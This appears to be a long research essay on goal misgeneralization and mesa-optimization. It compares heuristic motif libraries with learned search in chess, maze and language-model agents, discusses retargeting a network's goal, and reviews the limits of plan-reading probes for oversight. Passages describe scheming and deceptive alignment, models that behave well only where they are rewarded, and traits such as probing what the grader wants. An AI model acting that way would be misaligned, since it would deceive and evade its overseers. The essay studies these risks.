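Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had done nothing to make these choices consistent. Attractions an agent learned in its first training task often persisted after it trained on a second task with a different object.

Brown and Young could predict much of how the agents chose between objects by giving each colour and shape a value and adding the values. That makes a heuristic explanation plausible, since a few independent attractions would be enough to produce a fairly stable ranking of objects. But they studied only one kind of network in small mazes, and the result describes the agents' choices without showing how the agents found their way.

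The closest experiment to Barnett's switch statement uses a small language model (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026, *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*). The researchers labelled multiple-choice questions A or B and trained the model on answers from two characters. Alice answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on A questions alone. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in their label.

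A short calculation explains the result. Suppose a model mixes fixed policies with weights w_i, and policy i earns an average training reward r_i. The model's expected reward is

J = Σ w_i r_i

Increasing J by adjusting the weights eventually removes every policy that earns less than the best one, but it doesn't select against policies for what they would do on other tasks. In a variant of the experiment, the characters gave the option after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct answer. The same pattern appeared, so the failure isn't limited to refusals.

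Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the two policies into the model, so their result shows that reward can select a harmful set of conditions, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

### Whether the agents were searching

None of these experiments shows that an agent competently pursued the wrong goal without any internal search. Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization. Shah and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without explicit search, but this follows from their definition of the term, and they didn't examine their agents for search.

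Behaviour alone can't show whether a network plans. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied also learned from reward alone, and it turned out to contain a planner. Odd mistakes don't rule out planning. Even when one layer held a complete plan, the versions in other layers could contain errors, which Bush and colleagues think belong to intermediate stages of planning.

Two studies looked inside agents that had misgeneralized. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network that Langosco's team had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the network's choice in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The predictions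 were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even after controlling for the number of steps to reach it. A planner that minimizes path length should choose based on the number of steps. An attraction to nearby cheese, even with a wall in the way, looks more like a local rule. The choice between two destinations also resembles Barnett's switch statement. But the network represents the cheese's location internally, and the study didn't test whether it compares routes.

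The evidence from CoinRun is more indirect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper programs to decide when an expert should take over from a misgeneralizing agent. A helper that saw the game's image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that saw only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. This suggests the agent isn't trying to get the coin and failing, but it could still be planning routes to the right.

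The experiments therefore support the claim that a system can be competent and misdirected at once. Their results are compatible with heuristics being the cause, and a few favour that explanation, but a limited internal search could also explain most of them.

### Messy goals and deception

Joe Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* describes two ways a system could pursue goals. In a clean system, one part holds the goal and a separate engine of knowledge and reasoning works out how to achieve it. If the goal changed, the same engine would work towards the new one. A messy system has many heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations activate, and it may be impossible to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and isn't fully satisfied with the distinction.

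People combine flexible reasoning with local heuristics. Someone can reason through an unfamiliar task but also grab a cookie while passing the jar, without deciding to. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, though those instincts could fail in another market. Carlsmith expects varied tasks to favour flexible reasoning, and pressure for speed in a narrow range of tasks to favour local heuristics. Even somewhat superhuman systems may therefore still rely partly on local heuristics. He says this is quite compatible with worries about power-seeking, and gives humans as the example.

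Messiness matters more for what Carlsmith calls scheming, which is close to deceptive alignment: a model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If a model's goals are mixed up with its abilities, training can't turn it into a schemer by slightly changing a stored goal. Training might have to change many of the model's heuristics and patterns of attention before the new goal had any benefit.

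A messy schemer might also perform worse in training. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who cares deeply about animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities. The second would probably do the job less well because compassion would keep interfering. Training that selects for performance would likewise disfavor a schemer whose values interfered with its tasks. The comparison may not carry over to AI, and Carlsmith acknowledges that many people, including spies, do good work for purely strategic reasons.

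He also tentatively suggests that scheming may require stronger goal-directedness than the training tasks do. A helpful model could earn much of its reward through good habits, but a schemer has to base its good habits on a calculation that they are currently useful, and be ready to abandon them.

Goal misgeneralization therefore requires much less than deceptive alignment. It may need only heuristics that push behavior in the same direction, without the reasoning about training that some current language models already show.

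Heuristics can also imitate part of what deceptive alignment would produce. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model with six labels. When they trained it on any three, it refused questions with the other three. They designed it to mirror a deceptive model that learns to recognise its training tasks. The model behaves well only where it earns reward, but it could do so by responding to fixed labels. If its overseers disguised the labels, nothing would lead such a model to look for other signs that training had ended, whereas a deceptive model would look for them. The imitation is therefore easier to catch than a deceptive model, if someone thinks of the right test.

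### How broad the heuristics would have to be

The number of heuristics is a poor measure of what they can do, since a million rules for nearly identical positions might achieve very little. To be broad enough to pose a serious risk, a set of heuristics would have to produce sensible responses in new situations, work toward the same outcome, keep doing so over many steps, and find another way when the usual one is blocked.

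A library of chess motifs covers new positions well as long as they contain familiar patterns. If Leela relies on one, its strength without external search shows how well such a library can play. The library may not cover positions with unfamiliar patterns. Nobody seems to have run p.b.'s test with a withheld motif, and the ring attack on KataGo shows that a superhuman player can misjudge a whole family of positions. Leela's coverage is also limited to chess.

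A set of heuristics that covers more situations isn't necessarily safer. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) consider a system that plans with separate models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model can make the system better at pursuing the wrong goal. Heuristics that all promote one wrong goal would have the same problem, since each new one would remove a situation in which the system would otherwise have failed harmlessly.

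Leela's motifs do share a direction in ordinary positions, because training kept pushing the network toward moves that a strong search preferred. The mesa-optimization worry requires a shared direction that differs from the intended one. The late-layer caution that Sandmann and colleagues found comes closest to this, but whether it counts as a goal depends partly on how it is described. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because a broad goal and a more specific one can fit the same behaviour. In chess, for example, "win" and "win without exposing the king" would usually lead to the same move.

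Their argument is a good reason not to claim that a network has one particular goal, but it is less of an obstacle to predicting what the network will do. Researchers could adapt Brown and Young's method and give Leela many unfamiliar positions in which it must choose between, say, a safer king and extra material. If one set of scores predicted its choices, the motifs would share a direction in the sense that matters for risk, whether or not anyone called it a goal.

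Heuristics can produce long chains of action without looking far ahead. Leela's measured look-ahead covers only a few moves, but a game can last much longer. The board preserves the result of each move, and the network responds to each new position. A motif that wins a pawn needn't include the endgame in which the extra pawn becomes a queen, because other motifs can take over later. This works only while each intermediate position prompts a suitable next move. Heuristics would offer little guidance for a long plan of unfamiliar steps that don't look useful until the end.

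A motif library looks weakest at recovering from obstacles. A chess opponent creates one on almost every move, and Leela can handle the familiar ones. A learned exception lowers the score of a move that no longer works, and another motif can supply a different move. But a network may miss an obstacle that no exception covers, as KataGo usually missed the threat to its rings until it was too late. The Sokoban planner could find a way around obstacles even on unfamiliar layouts.

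A misdirected system that recovered from obstacles only as well as a library of tactical patterns would therefore be easier to stop than one that planned. People would still have to find an obstacle it couldn't handle, and in KataGo's case that took an opponent trained to find one.

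## Whether a motif library has a goal that can be found and replaced

Stopping a misdirected network doesn't correct it, and correction might be easier if the network contained a search. A search needs a standard for comparing its options. If researchers could find where the network stores that standard, they could read it and replace it with a better one. If the bad behavior came instead from thousands of motifs acting together, there might be no such standard to read or replace. The absence of search might therefore reduce the danger but also rule out one possible remedy.

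Researchers call a search retargetable if it still works when someone replaces its goal with any of many different goals. The goal slot is the place where the search reads its goal. Jenner doubts that Leela contains a search with a compact objective, and he notes in his post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that this means he also doubts it has a goal slot.

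### Wentworth's proposal

John Wentworth set out the remedy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's search and its internal concept of something its developers would be happy for it to pursue, such as human values, the user's intention, or corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction). They would then make that concept the search's goal. This assumes that the network has such a concept, which relies on a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different systems learning about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. It also assumes that the mesa-optimization argument is right and training produces a general-purpose search.

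If this worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because people would set the network's objective directly. They would still have the outer alignment problem of choosing a good objective. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects people would have to build the target from the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep a half-formed search from becoming dangerous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), an essay on the plan's difficulties, adds that the relevant concepts might exist inside the network but be very fuzzy.

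Wentworth allows that either assumption could fail. He says that a network with no retargetable search might not be very dangerous. This is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, a question Hubinger and colleagues left open. If a broad set of heuristics can be dangerous on its own, Wentworth's remedy can't be used on a system that needs it.

In a comment on the essay, Evan Murphy suggested a less demanding version. If researchers could read a search's goal but not rewrite it, they could restart training with changes each time they found the wrong goal, until they got the right one. This still requires the network to store a goal somewhere.

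### A maze search and a mating pattern

A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard method for finding routes. In a maze, it keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly extends the one with the lowest

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go. For h, a programmer can use the straight-line distance that comes from ignoring the walls. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance. That is enough to guarantee that A* finds a shortest route.

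Suppose the entrance is at (0, 0) and the search has reached two squares, (3, 1) and (0, 4), each in four steps. If the exit is at (6, 5), the straight-line distances from these squares are 5 and about 6.1. Adding the four steps gives f values of 9 and 10.1, so A* continues from (3, 1). If someone moves the exit to (0, 10), the distances become about 9.5 and 6, the f values become 13.5 and 10, and A* continues from (0, 4). Only the exit's coordinates have changed. The search procedure and the rule for computing h work for any exit in any maze.

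Those coordinates are a narrow goal slot. They can hold any location, but not an instruction to visit every room or stay out of sight.

A simple chess program with a hand-written search has a goal that can be found and replaced. It might score a finished game as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two numbers would make the program play to lose. To make it solve helpmates, in which the opponent cooperates, a programmer would also change how it chooses the opponent's replies. The code that generates moves and follows lines could stay unchanged.

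A library of mating patterns has no equivalent place for a goal such as "lose" or "help the opponent mate". The motif in the knight puzzle works without representing the aim of winning, so it has no aim to replace. A player trying to lose would need different patterns, ones for exposing its own king.

Reversing the scores in Leela's motif library wouldn't make it good at losing. Leela would then play the legal move to which it normally gives the lowest probability. That would often be a blunder, but Leela's training did little to make it rank bad moves by how quickly they lose. It might give probabilities close to zero to both a pointless rook move and a king move that allows a quick checkmate. An ordinary search with a reversed goal could tell those moves apart by following their consequences.

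A real chess engine is harder to retarget than this simple program because its search relies on heuristics that developers or training tuned for winning. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gave the example of changing Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Stockfish could still search, but its rules for spotting winning moves would no longer help, and neither would its endgame tables, which list the results of positions with few pieces.

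Leela's full engine would have the same problem, because the move probabilities and the estimates of the result that guide its tree search both concern winning. A programmer could replace the estimates with a count of pawns, but the probabilities would still direct the search toward winning moves. With enough visits the search could overcome this, but it would waste a lot of computation.

The commenter expected the loss of efficiency to be large in general, because specialised heuristics tend to multiply the speed of a search. A retargeted AI might then lose out to AIs that kept their original goals. Another commenter replied that an inefficient AI with good goals could be enough if researchers retargeted all the relevant systems. The two disagreed mainly about how much competition there would be.

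### Whether heuristics are tied to one goal

Rohin Shah made the best-known objection to Wentworth's plan in the same comments. He doubts that the systems people care about will contain retargetable search. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then its behaviour depends mostly on which plans it generates. Changing the standard the model uses to choose among them might not help much if they all serve the old goal.

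Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be treating search as guess-and-check. A* uses heuristics throughout and is still a search. Shah knew this, but saw A* as an example of the problem he had raised, because anyone who changed its goal would also have to change its heuristic. He thought a more powerful A* would need heuristics even more specialised than today's.

Wentworth's answer was relaxation, which means ignoring constraints. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the straight-line estimate. Relaxation can generate a new heuristic for each new goal. Other heuristics serve many goals in the same environment. Someone with little free time does well to find a gap in the calendar first, whether planning a holiday or a dentist visit.

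Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, the whole AI is an A* search with a single fixed goal. He saw no reason for its heuristics to stay general, since training would use them only for that goal and could make them more efficient by specialising them. In the second, the AI calls a search as a subroutine, much as a person might use a route planner. The subroutine might well accept any goal, but another part of the AI would choose its goals. Shah thought most of the alignment work would be in that other part.

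Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind, but one where the search itself selects most of the subgoals. The search calls itself on smaller problems, as in his example of the route to Seattle. Researchers would replace only the goal of the outermost call, which starts the process.

Shah accepted that a learned program could plausibly have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He also conceded that he had overlooked the recursion and that his point about goal-specific heuristics didn't clearly apply. But he still expected real systems to be much more specialised for their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth agreed that specifying the problem would be the main alignment work, and had never claimed to solve outer alignment.

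They also disagreed about whether someone with complete access to a person's brain could easily retarget the person's search. Shah expected that it would not be easy. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people already accept widely varied tasks. One colleague's job, for example, had included building a prototype office, housing 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But he conceded that most people seldom use this ability and mostly rely on stored responses. A person whose search had one permanent target would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

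Shah objected that if people could install a fixed goal in the outermost call without making the system less capable, training could presumably have done so first, using the concept of reward. Recursion doesn't fully resolve this difficulty, because it explains why the inner calls need to accept many goals but not why the outermost call should have a replaceable goal, or any stored goal at all. In Barnett's more capable agent, a fixed list of conditions determines the destination. Retargeting its route-finder would achieve little, because the next matching condition would send the agent somewhere else.

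The same problem could arise in a chess network that combined motifs with a little search. If motifs decided which lines the search examined, someone could replace the standard used to judge those lines and still get mostly the old moves.

### How far researchers have redirected trained networks

The closest thing to a goal that can be found and replaced in a small game-playing network comes from the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They found that eleven of these channels track where the cheese is. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5, in one of those eleven channels, often made the network head for the corresponding part of the maze.

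To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, used the edit to target each square in turn and computed

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves that lead directly to the square. In 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures look higher than they are, because P is an average per step. A ten-step route with P = 0.647 has only about a 1.3% chance of going to plan without a single deviation (0.647¹⁰), though the network might still arrive less directly.

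The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and the researchers couldn't steer the network to just any square they chose. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese. In another test, they replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere. This changed the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the activations came from a maze with cheese in the same place.

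It is debatable whether these edits changed the network's goal. They changed its record of where the cheese was, much as moving the exit changes the target coordinates in A* search. A similar edit to Leela might change its internal record of the black king's position from h8 to a8. Leela might then attack the wrong corner, but its motifs would still be patterns for checkmate. Bush and colleagues' edits to their Sokoban agent were even narrower. They changed the agent's route, but it still pushed boxes onto targets.

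Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the cheese and the corner attracted the network. They recorded the difference that cheese made to the activations and subtracted it, which made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding the same difference had no effect. When they made a similar adjustment for the corner, adding it strengthened the attraction, but subtracting it didn't weaken it. If the network had a simple control for each goal, adding and subtracting should both have worked.

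*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a less successful attempt to find a goal slot. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earns reward for many achievements, such as making tools and fighting monsters, so a general planner with changeable goals could have been useful to it. Probes could predict which item the agent would collect or make next, but probes given only the game's state did just as well. Attempts to steer the agent with the probes' patterns failed.

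Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as killing cows or making torches, then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task. When the researcher transferred the weights for two tasks at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

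Redirecting a library of heuristics might look like this. The changes were small, but the researcher could find them only by training an agent on each new goal. There was no common place to write an arbitrary goal. The study concludes that people can partly redirect the agent's reflexes for particular goals, but that the agent has no long-term reasoning that they can retarget. The evidence that it lacks such reasoning is limited, because the probes tested only for simple, linear representations of a few candidate goals.

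The highest success rates come from a robot model that takes its goal from an instruction. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π₀.₅, a network that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written command. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. In one scene, the command was to pick up the bowl on the stove. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the internal features of "stove" with those of "wooden cabinet". The robot then moved the bowl from the cabinet in 20 of 20 attempts, compared with none when they inserted random features.

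Results varied across the six scenes. Sixteen features per word were enough in the stove scene, but the reverse swap succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts with sixteen and needed a larger set to reach 20. In one of the other scenes, random features also produced the new task in 5 to 14 of 20 attempts. The swaps worked best after the first layer, only partly after the sixth, and failed after the twelfth. By the later layers, information about the goal had spread beyond the word, but replacing the activations for the whole instruction and the camera images could still redirect the robot as late as the fourteenth layer.

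The instruction clearly gives this network a goal slot, but every new goal in the tests was a task that the robot already performed almost perfectly when told to. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose among learned goals, which is less than Wentworth's plan requires. The robot also doesn't always use the slot. In the set of tasks that includes the stove scene, it succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with no instruction, so Perales Valdes and Garg had to select scenes where the instruction mattered. Training does little to make a network read a goal when the scene already shows what to do, and Leela's training did even less, since the aim was the same in every game.

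### Why safer or bolder play is not a new goal

The adjustment that recovered most of Leela's forgotten puzzles also redirected a network without retraining it. Sandmann and colleagues began with features that Stockfish's developers had defined by hand, such as the threats that the opponent is making. For each feature c, they measured the policy's preference as

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(s_m) − c(s)]

where s is the current position, s_m is the position after move m, and π(m) is the policy's probability for that move. They then worked out which change to the activations would most affect this preference, averaged it over positions from ordinary games, and applied the same change in every puzzle.

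Suppose, with invented numbers, that Leela scores a move by adding its value for attack to its value for safety. A sacrifice has 3 for attack and −2 for safety, so it scores 1. A quiet move has 0.5 and 1.5, so it scores 2, and Leela plays it. If someone halves the weight on safety but leaves these values unchanged, the sacrifice scores 2 and the quiet move 1.25, so Leela plays the sacrifice.

The adjustment didn't change Leela's goal either. It was useful because it helped Leela find winning moves, which is what training had selected for. Making the weight on safety negative would produce reckless play, but it wouldn't give Leela the patterns it would need to force its own defeat. A network whose goal had been replaced should pursue the new one competently. If Leela had been given the goal of losing, it would find ways to lose even against an opponent trying to prevent it.

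The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because enough changes in preference can amount to a new goal. In Craftax, the agent competently pursued the new tasks, although the transferred weights may have done little more than strengthen some reflexes. But it had already learned many of the necessary skills, and the researcher had trained a separate agent to find out which weights to change. Retargetable search would be more useful for safety because it could make an agent competent at goals it had never been trained to pursue.

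### Reading the plan instead of the goal

Overseers may be able to learn something useful from a network's planned actions even if it has no goal slot. This makes it appealing to check an AI's plans for signs of a coup, as the reader of Jenner's post suggested. In the knight puzzle, a probe that identifies h4 as the rook's next square helps explain the knight move before anyone plays it. The probe would be just as useful if the plan came from a motif, since the motif also has to include h4.

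Shah preferred other safety methods to Wentworth's for a related reason. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other, and one might show that its opponent's internal activity concerns making pathogens. Even a partial reading of that activity could alert people to a problem, whereas retargeting the search needs tools good enough to find and rewrite a goal.

Jenner has other reasons for caution besides the simplicity of chess. Chess probably favours look-ahead more than some of the areas where people would want to monitor AI, and even in chess much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions, where look-ahead seems to matter less. Researchers also have to train a probe on examples where they already know the plan. Outside chess, with no stronger engine to consult, there may be no examples where people know for certain why an AI acted as it did. Jenner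 was reasonably optimistic that researchers could eventually find out whether Leela is aiming to win, but only with a lot more work.

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, a probe could often identify the next move of a winning combination even though Leela went on to play something else. An overseer who relied on the probe would sometimes flag a plan that the network was about to override. The warning might still be useful, since a small adjustment was enough to make Leela act on many of these combinations.

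Plans also become harder to read as they get longer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations, all at once so that the decoder couldn't use its earlier guesses to infer later ones.

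The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time from activations taken just after the model finished reasoning. At best, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, using activations from before the reasoning began. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain information about later moves. But a decoder that got each move right about 59% of the time, with independent errors, would also score 7.3%. The test may be somewhat harsh, since an open grid often has several equally short routes across it.

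The same study suggests that reading a goal and replacing it are separate problems. A probe could roughly work out the goal square's location from the model's activations. But when Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a grid with the goal or the agent elsewhere, the model's choice of move changed only if they patched every layer at once.

A motif library would add a problem that better probes couldn't solve. One motif can win a pawn and another can later promote it, so an overseer who could read the network's next three moves would see each part but never a plan to promote. Harm could build up in the same way from steps that looked harmless. To catch it, overseers would have to track where the system's actions were leading as well as what it was about to do next.

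## How far results from board games carry over to language models and agents

Mesa-optimization risk arguments mainly concern systems more capable than Leela. Today these are language models and the agents built from them, which write out their reasoning, run programs and retry when something fails. A library of tactical patterns inside Leela is evidence about these systems only if they choose their actions in a similar way, and the researchers who studied Leela doubt that language models and agents do.

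### What a chess network leaves out

Jenner told Filan that his team's findings are unusually clean because chess is a simple domain, and that planning inside a language model might look quite different. Leela receives the complete position, and the rules determine exactly what each legal move does. An agent working for a user has to infer the situation from a partial description and often can't predict what its actions will do.

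A simple domain also makes look-ahead easier to find. Jenner's team could look for the rook's move to h4 because a chess move ends on a definite square. They first planned to probe for whole future positions, but this proved difficult even in chess. When several futures were plausible, it was unclear whether the network would represent the most likely position, the probability of each one, or a separate future for every possible first move. This problem would be worse for a future paragraph or business negotiation. Failing to find look-ahead in a language model is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

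The chess results also come from a narrow set of positions. Jenner writes in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the effects were noisy and often small until his team discarded the puzzles that a weaker network could solve. He guesses that some look-ahead happens in every position, because networks probably have trouble switching circuits off, but that heuristics often determine the move without it. He thinks a similar filter could be useful outside chess. Researchers could collect tasks that a large language model solves and a small one doesn't, although the large model might succeed because it knows more facts rather than because it plans better.

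A possible step between board-game networks and language models is to study chess networks that, like Othello-GPT, read a list of moves and have to infer the position. Jenner thinks it would be interesting to test whether such a network plans using the board it has inferred. These networks tend to be much weaker than Leela, so he is less confident that they plan at all.

p.b.'s reservation concerns the single forward pass. p.b. became interested in learned search partly because it might show whether language models can reach human abilities without new algorithms. But p.b. cautions that the chess results don't transfer straightforwardly, because language models can use many passes to solve one problem.

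### Search around a network that doesn't search

Sandmann and colleagues tested Leela's full engine on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, in which the network abandons a winning move, and limited how many positions the engine could examine. They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from the network's next-to-last layer, before the last layer could override them. The table shows how often each version played the winning move.

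| Positions examined | Normal network | Move probabilities from one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a limit of one position, the engine plays the network's top-ranked move, so the normal version fails every puzzle. With a limit of 2,048 positions, it solves nearly all of them using the same network weights. Even if the network were purely a motif library, the engine could still search.

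The network's biases still affect the search. The normal version has to search more positions to find the same moves because its bias toward cautious moves sends early visits elsewhere. In 49 of the puzzles, the search that supplies Leela's training targets missed the solution. In most of these, the network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits. KataGo's losses to ring attacks are a larger example of the same weakness.

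### Written reasoning, tools and repeated attempts

Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's engine to language models that reason in writing. On this view, the language model acts as the policy that guides a search over possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful chains, much as Leela learns from its tree search.

The comparison is reasonable because of how language models produce text. Each forward pass adds one token, a word or part of a word, and the next pass runs the same weights on that token and everything before it. The text therefore works as a memory. The Sokoban network that learned to plan also has a memory and runs the same weights repeatedly, but Leela's policy network lacks both features.

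A language model could carry out a search across several passes even if each pass only applied learned patterns and contained no search itself. One pattern might lead it to write a plan, another to identify a flaw, and a third to write a different plan. The whole process would be a search if the model then chose the plan that did best by some standard.

Tools can supply the evaluation. A programming agent can write a correction, run the tests and try again if they fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

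1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.05, twenty independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because the same network makes the same kinds of mistake each time. But an agent can also learn from its failures, which the formula doesn't include. For example, GLM-5.1, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, repeatedly plans, acts and evaluates its intermediate results, and may change its approach hundreds of times before finishing.

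Programmers write some of the loops that agents run in, just as they wrote Leela's tree search. But a language model can learn to propose, check and abandon ideas without anyone programming those steps, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever reasoning earns reward. This learned search is much closer than a programmed loop to what Hubinger and colleagues described. Whether it counts as a mesa-optimizer depends mainly on whether it has an objective of its own.

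In the simplest case, the objective is the user's instruction, which people can read and replace. The instruction is a kind of goal slot, but Rohin Shah's objection to retargeting also applies here. The model's habits determine which plans it considers, and it might evaluate them by a standard it never writes down.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly changes which reasoning patterns a model uses. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* tracked patterns of written reasoning during training and found that each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable. Training improved performance by making the model use some patterns more often, mainly through a small number of critical tokens. This resembles learning when to use each pattern in a library. But one of those patterns could be "try several approaches and check them", so training could increase search just by making the model use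 that pattern more often.

### Planning before the words appear

Language models also do some planning inside the network before they write. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained features for "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

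When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though this broke the rhyme. This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than Jenner's team had for Leela, because that team's edits only made Leela play worse.

In a test by other researchers, Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, improvised on the rhyming task instead of choosing the last word in advance. On short programming exercises it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even when the exercises were similar. In a later comparison of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger models planned more. In one test, an internal feature for the coming word "accountant" made the model write "an" instead of "a". The models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far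 ahead. The leading models of late 2026 are more capable than any of these, so these limits may no longer apply to them.

The rhyming example has features of both motifs and search. Recalling words that sound like "grab it" and fit a line about a carrot is close to pattern recognition. Holding two candidates at once is a small step towards search, but the experiment doesn't show the model composing a line for each candidate and comparing them. The part that writes toward the chosen word seems fairly general, since it worked with a word the researchers had picked, and in that limited sense it is retargetable. But its goal is only the end of a line, and replacing "rabbit" with "green" doesn't change any goal the model may have for a conversation.

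A language model that looks only a few words ahead in a single forward pass could still write a hundred-step plan and consult it later. How far a network looks ahead in one pass is therefore a poor guide to how far ahead the whole agent can plan.

### How training could spread a strategy

If written reasoning lets a model search, what matters next is which aims training gives it. A strategy can become common without training rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

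ΔT = Cov(w, t) / w̄

T is the share of a model's responses that have some trait, and t is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 for one without it. Training multiplies the chance of each response by a factor proportional to w, and w̄ is the average of w. The trait spreads if responses with it tend to earn more reward.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's responses begin by working out what the grader wants, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training makes responses more common in proportion to their success, the share that begins this way rises from 50% to 60% after one round and about 69% after two, whether or not the grader notices the trait.

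The study tested the idea with a very simple policy, a table of possible responses. The reward depended only on the quality of each response, not on its traits. Traits still became more common if they tended to accompany good responses and rarer if they tended to accompany poor ones.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a broader framework for measuring such pressures. They verified it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

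A toy calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter so much. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either with a local habit that works only on that task or with a general habit of finding out what the grader rewards. The general habit starts out one-thousandth as strong as each local one, and each training update doubles the strength of both habits that apply to the task. After 20 updates on a single task, the general habit is still one-thousandth as strong as the local one. If the 20 updates are spread over 20 tasks instead, each local habit doubles once while the general habit doubles 20 times, making it about 500 times as strong as each local one.

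These numbers are invented, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it dominates. This threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. The result depends on the general strategy carrying over fully from one task to the next. The strategy would lose its advantage if a model had to relearn it for each task.

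The argument resembles Hubinger and colleagues' case for learned search, which holds that varied tasks favor one general procedure over many separate policies. But the framework of van der Weij and colleagues describes how any trait spreads, so it isn't direct evidence for internal search or a represented goal. A simple rule such as "look for the grading script" could spread too. Leela is also trained only to win the same game, so its lack of a general strategy would be weak evidence about a model trained on thousands of different tasks.

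### Models that follow the grader

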